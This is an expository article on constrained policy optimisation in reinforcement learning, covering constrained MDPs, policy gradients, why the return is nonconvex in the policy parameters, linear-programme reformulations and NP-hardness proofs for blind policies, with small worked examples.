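# Approximate first-order stationary points in constrained policy optimisation

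## What problem does constrained policy optimisation pose?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. In constrained policy optimisation, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping other running totals, such as energy use or time spent near a hazard, below a ceiling. For many kinds of policy, no known algorithm finds the best one in reasonable time on every problem, so much of the theory guarantees only an approximate first-order stationary point. This is a setting of the agent's adjustable numbers from which no small permitted change gives more than a slight improvement.

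The limits usually stand for safety. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car in a city. The policy that reaches the destination fastest may pass close to other cars and pedestrians, and because their movements are partly random, nobody can guarantee that the car avoids a collision. A designer could reward the car for staying safe, but would have to tune the size of that reward by hand, and too large a reward can produce a car that stays safe by never reaching its destination. A constraint lets the designer state the limit directly.

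### States, policies and returns

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a reward r(s, a) follows. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's decision rule: it gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The policy parameters θ are the numbers that fix those probabilities, and the expected return is

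F(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E is the average over everything random, including the starting state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 0 only the first few steps matter; with γ near 1 the agent weighs early and late rewards almost equally. Paternain and colleagues also relate discounting to a random stopping time. If the task survives each step with probability γ, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ, which is exactly the weight on the reward at that step. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99.

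In the simplest case, the parameters θ are a table with one probability for each state and action. In a softmax table, the entries can be any real numbers, and a formula turns them into probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe both as complete because they can represent any policy that assigns probabilities to actions state by state. Large problems have too many states for a table, so practitioners let θ be the weights of a neural network. The network may not be able to represent the best overall policy.

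### Adding the constraint

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more extra signals and a limit on each. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the extra signals are costs, and a policy is feasible if the expected discounted total of each cost is no greater than its limit. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use a utility that must reach at least a given level. The difference is only one of sign. For a cost with expected total J(θ) and limit d, put G(θ) = d − J(θ); for a utility with expected total U(θ) and required level b, put G(θ) = U(θ) − b. Both problems then read

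maximise F(θ) subject to G(θ) ≥ 0.

When there are several constraints, G is a list of numbers, none of which may be negative. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for a wider family of problems, in which F and G may be nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. In an ordinary CMDP, F and G are both linear in the occupancy measure.

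The model is decades old, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph, whose contents, as listed by Routledge, include the control of flow and service in a single-server queue. Recent papers use variants of the model. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) limits the long-run average cost instead of the discounted total, while *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) minimises one discounted cost under ceilings on others. The latter also restates a classical result that justifies the definition of a policy above: when the model is known exactly and does not change over time, a policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as one that depends on the whole history.

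A CMDP limits an average, which is weaker than what many people mean by safety. Paternain and colleagues start from the stricter requirement that the agent remain in a safe set of states at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. They have no straightforward way to optimise a policy under that requirement, so they instead limit the discounted sum of the per-step probabilities, which has the CMDP form. Tightening this limit recovers the stricter guarantee, though in the discounted case only up to a chosen time.

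The smallest useful example has one state and one decision. The agent takes either a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a safe action, with neither, and the episode ends. The single parameter θ is the probability of the risky action, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. Expected reward and expected cost both equal θ, so

F(θ) = θ and G(θ) = 0.5 − θ,

and the answer is θ = 0.5.

Without the constraint, the agent should always take the risky action, but with it the agent has to randomise, because always taking the risk breaks the limit and never taking it earns nothing. The resulting policy satisfies the constraint even though half of all episodes incur the full cost of 1. A fixed penalty of w per unit of cost would not have led to this policy. The penalised objective is (1 − w)θ, which is largest at θ = 1 if w is below 1 and at θ = 0 if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, every θ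 scores the same.

### How samples give a gradient

The gradient ∇F(θ) is the list of slopes of F, one per parameter. Gradient ascent moves each parameter a little in proportion to its slope, measures the slopes again and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the slopes look difficult to measure because changing θ changes the agent's actions, which affect the states it reaches later through unknown transition probabilities.

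The policy gradient theorem removes the difficulty. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it for any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in θ. In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues it is

∇F(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π_θ(a|s) makes a more likely in s. The average weights each state by its discounted frequency under the current policy, and each action by the probability that the policy takes it in that state. As Sutton and colleagues emphasise, the formula contains no derivative of the state frequencies.

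Sampled trajectories are therefore enough to estimate it:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. At each step t, add up the discounted rewards from that step onwards. This total is a noisy stand-in for Q, correct on average.
3. Multiply the total by ∇ log π_θ for the action taken, weight the result by γᵗ, and sum over the steps.
4. Average over many trajectories.

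This is essentially Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm. The derivative of the logarithm divides by the probability of the action, which corrects for the policy sampling its favoured actions more often. Sutton and colleagues note that REINFORCE learns slowly, and they show how a learned approximation of Q can replace the raw totals. The same method gives the gradient of the constraint when costs replace rewards.

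In the one-state example, the risky action has reward 1 and ∇ log π = 1/θ, while the safe action has reward 0. At θ = 0.25, a single episode therefore gives a gradient estimate of 4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The mean of this estimate is 1, which is the slope of F. At θ = 0.01 the mean is still 1, but the estimate is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so it takes many more episodes for the sample average to get close to 1.

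### Optima and stationary points

Convexity and concavity help describe where gradient ascent can end up. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points lies inside it. The interval from 0 to 0.5 is convex, but the union of the intervals from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1 is not. A function is concave if its graph never falls below the chord between any two points on it, as with −x². The negative of a concave function is convex, and textbooks on minimisation state the same results for convex functions.

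The function f(x) = (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5), from Udell's (2025) lecture notes *Optimality conditions and convexity*, is nonconvex. Between x = 0 and x = 6, it rises to a peak of about 3.1 near x = 1.85, falls to a trough near x = 4.15, and rises again to 15 at x = 6. The end point x = 6 is the global optimum because no permitted x gives a higher value. The peak near x = 1.85 is a local optimum because no nearby point is higher, though some points further away are. Gradient ascent with small steps from anywhere left of the trough ends at this peak, where the value is about a fifth of the global maximum.

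In a problem without limits, a stationary point is a point where the slope is zero. The cubic has two, the peak and the trough. This definition is too narrow for a problem with limits because it excludes the end point x = 6, where the slope is steep but the only way up leads out of the permitted range. A first-order stationary point is therefore a point from which no small permitted move improves the objective to first order, meaning as judged by slopes alone. The peak, the trough and the end point all qualify, although the trough is the worst point in its neighbourhood.

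A stationary point may also be neither a local maximum nor a local minimum. In one variable, the function x³ has zero slope at x = 0 but is higher to the right and lower to the left. With more variables, such a point is called a saddle point. Udell's example is x₁² − x₂² at the origin, where the surface rises along the x₁ axis and falls along the x₂ axis.

These distinctions disappear when the objective is concave and the permitted set is convex. If some permitted point is better than the current one, the line segment between them stays inside the permitted set. Along that segment, the objective's graph lies on or above the rising straight line that joins its endpoints, so even a small step towards the better point is an improvement. Therefore, if no small permitted step improves the objective, the current point is a global optimum. The one-state example meets both conditions because its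 objective is a straight line, which counts as concave, and its permitted set is the interval from 0 to 0.5.

Concavity is sufficient for this outcome but not necessary. Course notes from Brown University explain that, in minimisation, a nonconvex function may have no local minima other than global ones, so gradient descent can still find the best answer.

### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and computer scientists usually call such an algorithm efficient. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that proof may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every question in NP. Many routing, packing and scheduling problems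 are NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient algorithm correctly solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. Particular instances, and even typical ones, may still be easy. A family of constrained policy problems can be NP-hard and still include the one-state example, which can be solved with a line of algebra.

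Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, describe two kinds of method for solving nonconvex problems. Global methods find the true optimum, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Local methods can handle problems as large as training a neural network, but they don't show how far the result is from the optimum.

Ying and colleagues observe that F and G may not be concave in θ, even for ordinary cumulative rewards, and conclude that finding the global optimum in constrained policy optimisation is NP-hard in general. They cite a source for this but do not prove it, and nonconcavity alone would not establish NP-hardness, since some nonconcave problems are easy. The difficulty depends largely on which policies θ can represent and on what the agent can observe.

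### What training has to work with

Training can follow gradients because they can be estimated from trajectories. But the gradients of F and G at the current θ show only how small changes to the policy affect return and cost. Agarwal and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point the "folklore guarantee" for policy gradient methods. The early theory already had this limitation. Sutton and colleagues describe their algorithm as convergent to a locally optimal policy, but their theorem shows only that the gradient tends to zero, which is also true when the algorithm converges to a saddle point.

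The constraint also makes it harder to decide when to stop. In the one-state example, the slope of F is 1 everywhere, including at the answer θ = 0.5, so an algorithm that waited for the gradient of the return to vanish would go past the answer. A sensible stopping test must compare the slopes of F and G, using the Lagrangian, a weighted sum of the two functions. Even a correct test uses only local information. It can show that no small permitted step improves the return to first order, but not whether a very different policy that is just as safe would have five times the return.

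## Why is the return a nonconvex function of the policy parameters?

The probability that an agent follows a particular path through its environment is a product with one factor for each decision. The return is an average over these paths, so it is a sum of such products, and sums of products are seldom concave. Papers usually call such a problem nonconvex, even when the agent is maximising.

### Multiplying action probabilities

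Let ρ(s₀) be the probability of starting in state s₀, and let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … then has probability

ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Only the factors π depend on the policy. If an episode lasts H steps, each path contributes a product of H action probabilities, so the return is a polynomial of degree at most H in those probabilities. It is linear when H = 1 and can be curved once H is at least 2.

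Agarwal and colleagues use a five-state MDP to show that two decisions are enough to make the return nonconvex, even when the policy is a plain table. In states s₁ and s₂, the agent moves either up or right. It earns the reward r only by moving right in s₁ and then up in s₂. If it makes these moves with probabilities p and q, the return is pqr.

| Policy | p | q | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 r |
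| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 r |
| Halfway between them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 r |

The first two returns average 5/16 r. A concave function would be at least that high at the halfway policy, but the return there is only 4/16 r. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, by He and Cevher, does the calculation directly in the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues do it for a softmax table, choosing entries that produce the same probabilities, so the returns are the same for both kinds of table.

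The surface pq is a saddle. Along the line p = q it equals p², which curves upwards, and along the line p + q = 1 it equals p(1 − p), which curves downwards. The worst policy, p = q = 0, is a stationary point because raising either probability alone doesn't change the return. It isn't a local maximum, since raising both together increases the return slightly. The only local maximum on the square is the best policy, p = q = 1.

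When episodes have no fixed length, the polynomial becomes an infinite series. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it stays where it is, and the episode ends when it leaves. If it stays with probability p, the return is

F(p) = p + γp² + γ²p³ + … = p/(1 − γp).

For γ = 0.9, the return is 0 at p = 0, about 0.91 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 1, so the curve lies far below the chord between its ends. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove that the discounted return is always a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) of the action probabilities. They also prove that its degree is at most k along the straight line between two tabular policies that differ in k states. When k = 1, the return can only rise, only fall or stay constant along the line. In the staying example, it rises. The return can therefore dip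 between two good policies only if they differ in at least two states.

### What softmax and neural networks add

With a tabular softmax policy, the return is generally a nonlinear function of the action probabilities, which are themselves a nonlinear function of the parameters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the expected reward can be nonconcave in the softmax parameters even with one state and one decision, where it is linear in the action probabilities.

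The return can be nonconvex even when there are only two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. Let θ be the softmax logit of the better action minus that of the worse one. The expected reward is then 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), an S-shaped curve that is convex for negative θ and concave for positive θ. For example, it is about 0.02 at θ = −4 and 0.5 at θ = 0, but only 0.12 at the midpoint θ = −2, well below the average of the other two values. The curve always rises, so it has no suboptimal local maximum, but it is nearly flat for very negative θ. Its slope is about 0.018 at θ = −4, against 0.25 at θ = 0, so gradient ascent that starts at θ = −4 will move slowly.

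In a neural network, the parameters pass through several nonlinear functions before they become probabilities. Each weight also affects the agent's behaviour in many states, so a network of ordinary size usually can't change what the agent does in one state without affecting others, whereas a table can. This sharing of parameters can create bad local maxima that the table doesn't have.

### One probability for two decisions

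Consider an agent that chooses between actions A and B twice, and has to use the same probability p of choosing A both times. The sequence AA pays 1, BB pays 0.8, and a mixture of the two actions pays nothing. Without discounting, the return is

F(p) = p² + 0.8(1 − p)².

The slope of the return is 3.6p − 1.6, which is zero at p = 4/9. The return has its minimum there, about 0.44, and rises to 0.8 at p = 0 and to 1 at p = 1, so both endpoints are local maxima.

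Gradient ascent goes to p = 0 from any start below 4/9 and to p = 1 from any start above it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from 4/9 grows by 36 per cent at each step, so the agent takes eight steps to reach p = 0 from p = 0.4, or p = 1 from p = 0.5. If the starting value is uniformly random, the agent ends with the worse policy, p = 0, 44 per cent of the time. It gets stuck at p = 0 because a small increase in p mostly replaces BB with a mixed sequence that earns no reward. The gain from AA grows only with p², so near p = 0 it is too small to offset that loss.

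A full table removes this obstacle by allowing a path from always playing B to always playing A along which the return never falls. No such path exists with a single shared probability. The table holds one probability of A for the first step, a second for use after A, and a third for use after B. An agent that always plays B can first raise its probability of A after A to 1, which leaves the return unchanged because the agent never reaches that situation. It can then raise its first-step probability p from 0 to 1, always repeating its first choice, and the return rises linearly as 0.8 + 0.2p. Gradient ascent may still miss this path, since the return has zero slope with respect to a parameter for a situation that never arises.

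*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a similar example in which the task never ends. An agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and each move between states costs 2. When γ is above 1/2, the best policy is to choose right in both states, because a single cost of 2 is less than the discounted cost of staying left forever. The agent chooses right with the same probability θ in both states, so the policy class includes the best policy, at θ = 1.

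From the second step onwards, the agent is in whichever state it last chose, and its expected cost per step is 1 + 2θ − 3θ². This is 1 at θ = 0, rises to 4/3 at θ = 1/3 and then falls to 0 at θ = 1. An agent that starts with a small θ therefore learns to stay left, at a cost of 1 per step. Bhandari and Russo stress that it gets stuck even though its policy class contains the optimal policy. Exact gradients wouldn't help, because the local minimum is in the expected cost itself and doesn't come from sampling noise.

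### How a constraint can split the feasible set

Suppose that switching actions wears out a machine, and the designer of the two-step agent requires it to repeat its action with probability at least 0.82. In the notation of the constrained problem,

G(p) = p² + (1 − p)² − 0.82 ≥ 0.

G is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 and negative between them. The feasible set is therefore two separate intervals, p ≤ 0.1 and p ≥ 0.9. If G were concave, the feasible set would be a single interval.

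The return is at least 0.818 in the right-hand piece and at most 0.8 in the left-hand piece, so every policy on the right is better than every policy on the left. An algorithm that takes small steps can't cross from one piece to the other without breaking the constraint, because it would have to pass through p = 0.5, where the agent repeats its action only half the time.

Algorithms that tolerate temporary violations can cross the gap, but the slope of G can give them no direction or direct them towards the worse policy. At p = 0.5 the agent misses the required probability by 0.32, yet the slope of G, 4p − 2, is zero. At p = 0.48 the slope of F is 0.128, towards the better policy, while the slope of G is −0.08, towards the worse one. An algorithm that follows the slope of F + μG goes left from this point if the weight μ exceeds 1.6, although it would go right without the constraint. As μ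 increases, the dividing point between the two outcomes moves from 4/9 towards 1/2, so a heavier weight on safety enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the lower return.

The split again results from sharing one probability. With the full table, an agent that always repeats its first action satisfies the constraint whatever that action is, so its policy can move from all-B to all-A without violating the constraint. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy, then the set of tabular policies whose return is at least some level λ is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside the set joins any two of its members.

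Their path doesn't depend on the reward, so the same path keeps every constraint satisfied. The feasible set of a tabular CMDP is therefore connected under their assumption, however many constraints there are. They extend the theorem to certain neural networks, but the first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, which they concede is impractical for large problems.

Connectedness also doesn't guarantee that every stationary point is a maximum. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a volcano-shaped function. The set of points above any given height is a ring or a disc, and so is connected, but the bottom of the crater is a stationary point. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that can't fully observe the state, a case they leave for future work. The two-step agent observes nothing, and its high-return policies form separate pieces, since a return of at least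 0.7 requires p below about 0.07 or above about 0.82.

### The same problem in terms of visits

A change of variables removes the nonconvexity of the tabular problem. Instead of the action probabilities, the unknowns are now the discounted visit frequencies that make up the occupancy measure,

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to 1. A visit to the pair (s, a) at step t adds γᵗ r(s, a) to the discounted reward, so summing over all visits gives

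F = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. This is linear in x. The expected total of a cost c is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), which is linear too.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. It starts in s′ with probability ρ(s′). It arrives in s′ at step t + 1 with probability Σ P(s′|s, a) · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). Multiplying this by γᵗ⁺¹, adding up over t and including the start gives one balance equation for each state s′:

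Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) x(s, a).

The left side counts discounted visits to s′, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Conversely, any nonnegative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover that policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

In a state that the agent never visits, any choice will do. The CMDP with cost limit d therefore becomes:

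- maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
- subject to the balance equation for every state,
- Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,
- and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, so every local optimum is global. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) gives the version without the cost limit, and each further constraint of the CMDP adds one linear constraint. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* applies the approach to countably many states and actions, where the programme has infinitely many variables and needs a finite approximation. For continuous states and actions, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) relies on an earlier theorem that the set of occupancy measures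 is convex.

The example from Agarwal and colleagues shows the effect of the change of variables. Averaging the two tables gave p = q = 1/2 and a return of 4/16 r. If we average the two occupancy measures instead and recover the policy, the agent still moves right in s₁ with probability 1/2. But the first policy reaches s₂ three times as often as the second, so its behaviour there gets three times the weight, and q becomes 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8. The return is then 1/2 · 5/8 · r = 5/16 r, the average of the two original returns. Zeng and colleagues build their connecting path from mixtures of this kind.

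All the curvature in a CMDP therefore comes from the map from θ to x. In the one-state example with the risky action, x(risky) equals θ, so the return was a straight line in θ.

The linear programme can't generally replace training, because it requires the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. Just 30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible states. Policy gradient methods require only sampled trajectories and a manageable number of parameters, but they optimise over θ, and the return is nonconvex in θ.

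### When the policy class is restricted

With a full table, the agent can reach every x that satisfies the balance equations. A smaller policy class reaches only some of them, and that subset may not be convex. In the two-step example, the occupancy of the final step consists of the probabilities of the four sequences. An agent with a full table can produce any four nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. With a single shared probability p, it can produce only

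x(AA) = p², x(AB) = x(BA) = p(1 − p), x(BB) = (1 − p)².

As p increases from 0 to 1, these points trace a curve from always BB to always AA. The midpoint between its ends is half AA and half BB, with no mixed sequences. No value of p produces this midpoint, because the agent avoids mixed sequences only at p = 0 or p = 1. The agent could reach it by flipping a coin at the start of each episode and remembering the result, but its policy class doesn't include policies with that memory. The return x(AA) + 0.8x(BB) is linear in x, but along this curve it has a local maximum at each end.

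Some restrictions are harmless. Müller and Montúfar show that linear restrictions on the policy in one state at a time remain linear in x. For example, a rule that the agent must choose A in state s with probability at least 0.1 becomes

x(s, A) ≥ 0.1 · Σ_b x(s, b).

A rule that links two states behaves differently. If the agent must choose A with the same probability in s₁ and s₂, the two ratios x(s, A)/Σ_b x(s, b) must be equal, and clearing the denominators leaves products of unknowns. With two actions the condition is

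x(s₁, A) · x(s₂, B) = x(s₁, B) · x(s₂, A).

The two-step curve satisfies this equation. If s₁ and s₂ are the situations after A and after B, both sides equal p²(1 − p)². The same products appear when Vlassis and colleagues require a policy to use one action distribution in all states. This requirement makes their linear programme bilinear, with state frequencies multiplied by action probabilities, and they prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

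Müller and Montúfar describe the general problem for agents with partial observations and no memory as optimising a linear objective under polynomial constraints. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) uses this formulation to compute policies. Müller and Montúfar also bound the number of stationary points for an agent that sees nothing and has two actions. Outside of exceptional cases, the discounted return has at most as many stationary points strictly between p = 0 and p = 1 as there are states, in addition to the two end points. With only one parameter, a computer can check them all. A neural network has many parameters and no comparably short list of candidates, so an algorithm that reaches one stationary point can't simply compare it with the others.

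## When is finding the best policy NP-hard, and when is it easy?

Papers on constrained policy optimisation often infer NP-hardness from nonconvexity in a single sentence. Ying and colleagues support this inference by citing a 1987 paper about quadratic programming. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives neither a proof nor a citation. Finding the best policy is NP-hard for many policy classes, but not for policies stored as full tables in an ordinary CMDP.

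### What the cited proof covers

The 1987 paper is by Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*. They start from the subset sum problem: given positive whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and a target d₀, do some of the numbers add up to exactly d₀? This problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. They rewrite it as

minimise (d₁y₁ + … + dₙyₙ − d₀)² + Σ yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), with every yⱼ between 0 and 1.

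Neither part of the objective can be negative. The sum Σ yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is zero only if every yⱼ is 0 or 1, so that each number is either in or out. The squared part is zero only if the chosen numbers hit the target. The global minimum is therefore zero exactly when the answer to the subset sum question is yes. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 8, the point y = (1, 1, 0) gives zero. With the target 9, no selection works and the minimum is positive. An efficient method for finding the global minimum of every such programme would answer every subset sum question. (Most of the paper is about local minima, which can be hard to recognise.)

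This shows that some nonconvex quadratic programmes are hard, but it doesn't show that any particular nonconvex problem is, because a large class can contain both hard and easy problems. *Undecidability and Hardness in Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming* (Liberti, 2019) concludes that no algorithm solves every mixed-integer nonlinear programme, yet that class includes every linear programme, and linear programmes are easy. To prove that policy optimisation is hard, one has to write a known hard problem as a policy problem.

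Finding the best policy for a finite CMDP with unrestricted randomised policies is not NP-hard unless P = NP. The problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measure x, and linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time.

The citation does support a weaker claim. Ying and colleagues allow F and G to be nonlinear functions of x, which covers Murty and Kabadi's programme. Let the agent start in one of n equally likely states and choose once between "take" and "leave". If it chooses "take" in state j with probability yⱼ, then x(j, take) = yⱼ/n, and minus the quadratic objective is a valid utility of x. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard even with a full table, but only because the utility is nonconcave. In an ordinary CMDP, where F and G are linear in x, any hardness must have another source.

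### An agent that observes nothing

One source of NP-hardness is a limit on what the agent can observe. Vlassis and colleagues study a "blind" agent, which sees neither the state nor the time and remembers nothing, so it must draw every action from a single distribution π. They prove that finding the best π is NP-hard by reduction from the independent set problem.

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set of at least j vertices is NP-complete, even for cubic graphs, in which every vertex has exactly three neighbours. Given a cubic graph with n vertices, the reduction builds an MDP as follows:

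- There is one state and one action for each vertex.
- The agent starts in a uniformly random state.
- Action v moves the agent to state v, wherever it was before.
- The agent pays 1/γ if it picks the vertex it is standing on or a neighbour of that vertex, and otherwise pays nothing.

Each state after the start is the agent's last pick, so the agent incurs a penalty whenever there is a collision, meaning that two consecutive picks are equal or adjacent. The agent should therefore spread its picks over many vertices that have no edges between them.

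Let G be the adjacency matrix of the graph, with a 1 for each pair of adjacent vertices and 0 elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. (In this proof only, G is a matrix and not the constraint.) Vlassis and colleagues multiply discounted totals by 1 − γ, so the state frequencies sum to 1. With μ for the uniform starting distribution, those frequencies are (1 − γ)μ + γπ, and the cost is

J(π) = ((1 − γ)μ + γπ)ᵀ · (1/γ)(G + I) · π.

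Every column of G + I sums to 4, because a vertex has three neighbours and itself. So μᵀ(G + I)π equals 4/n whatever π is, and

J(π) = 4(1 − γ)/(nγ) + πᵀ(G + I)π.

Only πᵀ(G + I)π depends on the policy. It is the probability that two independent draws from π collide.

The last ingredient is an identity that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965 and that has a short proof. If α is the size of the largest independent set, the smallest possible value of πᵀ(G + I)π is 1/α.

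1. Spread π evenly over a largest independent set. Two draws are never adjacent, and they are equal with probability 1/α, so the minimum is at most 1/α.
2. Now take any π that puts weight on two adjacent vertices u and v, and shift an amount t from v to u. The terms in t² are t² + t² − 2t² = 0, so the collision probability changes linearly in t. It therefore doesn't rise in at least one of the two directions. Move in that direction until u or v has no weight left.
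3. Repeat until no two vertices with weight are adjacent. This takes fewer than n moves and never raises the collision probability. The remaining vertices form an independent set of some size m, on which the collision probability is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is at least 1/m, and so at least 1/α.

The last step of the reduction sets the target cost to r = 1/j + 4(1 − γ)/(nγ). A blind policy with cost at most r exists exactly when 1/α ≤ 1/j, that is, when the graph has an independent set of at least j vertices. Writing down the MDP takes polynomial time, so an efficient algorithm for blind policies would solve the independent set problem efficiently. This holds for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

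The hardness result carries over to constrained problems, since an unconstrained problem is a constrained one whose constraint never binds. Satisfying the constraint can also be NP-hard in itself. Suppose the designer requires a collision cost of at most r and rewards something else. A feasible blind policy exists only if the graph has a large enough independent set, so even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

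A blind agent is less remote from practice than it sounds, because a softmax policy is blind when its input features are the same in every state. Finding the best policy is therefore also NP-hard for any family of policies that allows such features. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but it can come arbitrarily close. The resulting error can be made smaller than the gap between the best possible collision probabilities for sets of j and j − 1 vertices, which are 1/j and 1/(j − 1), so the hardness result still holds.

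### A ten-vertex example

The example graph has ten vertices, a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅. Edges join a₁ and a₂ to each of b₃, b₄ and b₅, and join b₁ and b₂ to each of a₃, a₄ and a₅. Three more edges join a₃ to b₃, a₄ to b₄ and a₅ to b₅. Every vertex has three neighbours, and the graph has 15 edges. With γ = 0.9, the constant part of the cost is 4 · 0.1/(10 · 0.9), or about 0.044.

| Blind policy | Collision probability | Cost |
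|---|---|---|
| The same action every time | 1 | 1.044 |
| Uniform over all ten actions | 0.4 | 0.444 |
| Uniform over a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 0.25 | 0.294 |
| Uniform over a₁ to a₅ | 0.2 | 0.244 |

Under the uniform policy, all 100 ordered pairs of draws are equally likely. The two draws are the same in 10 pairs and adjacent in 30, since each edge counts in both orders. The two largest independent sets are the five a's and the five b's, so the last row gives the global optimum.

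The uniform policy is a saddle point. Every action collides with the next draw with probability 0.4, so shifting a little weight between actions has no first-order effect. Moving weight t from each b to each a improves the collision probability to 0.4 − 20t², while moving t from a₁ to a₂ worsens it to 0.4 + 2t².

The uniform policy on a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ is a strict local minimum of the cost. No two of these four vertices are adjacent, and each of the other six has two neighbours among them. A vertex from the four therefore collides with a draw from the policy with probability 1/4, and a vertex outside them does so with probability 1/2. Moving a small weight δ to the outside vertices raises the collision probability by about δ/2. Moving weight among the four also raises it, because their weights become unequal.

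On the straight line from this policy to the optimum on the a's, the collision probability after a fraction t of the way is 0.25 + 0.3t − 0.35t². The cost climbs from 0.294 to about 0.359 and doesn't fall below 0.294 until t passes 6/7. Gradient descent can easily end up at the worse policy. If it starts near the uniform policy with the same small extra weight on a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, the exact gradient is symmetric between the a's and b's at every step, so it finishes at a cost of 0.294, about 20 per cent above the optimum.

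This instance is computationally easy. Every edge joins an a to a b, so the graph is bipartite, and efficient algorithms find the largest independent set in any bipartite graph. The example shows only what a local method can miss.

### Policies with irrational probabilities

Solutions to many NP-hard problems are easy to check. For example, someone who has found a large independent set can prove it by listing the vertices. It is uncertain whether the best blind policy can be checked as easily, because its probabilities may be irrational and have no finite decimal form.

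Vlassis and colleagues show this with a second MDP. The agent starts in one of n states and incurs a cost of cᵢ for each step in state i. Only action i moves it from state i to a final state, where the cost is zero, and the agent can't see which state it is in. With two states, costs of 1 and 2, and γ = 0.8, the best blind policy plays action 1 with probability (6√2 − 7)/4, or about 0.371. Its cost is (1 + √2)²/12, or about 0.486.

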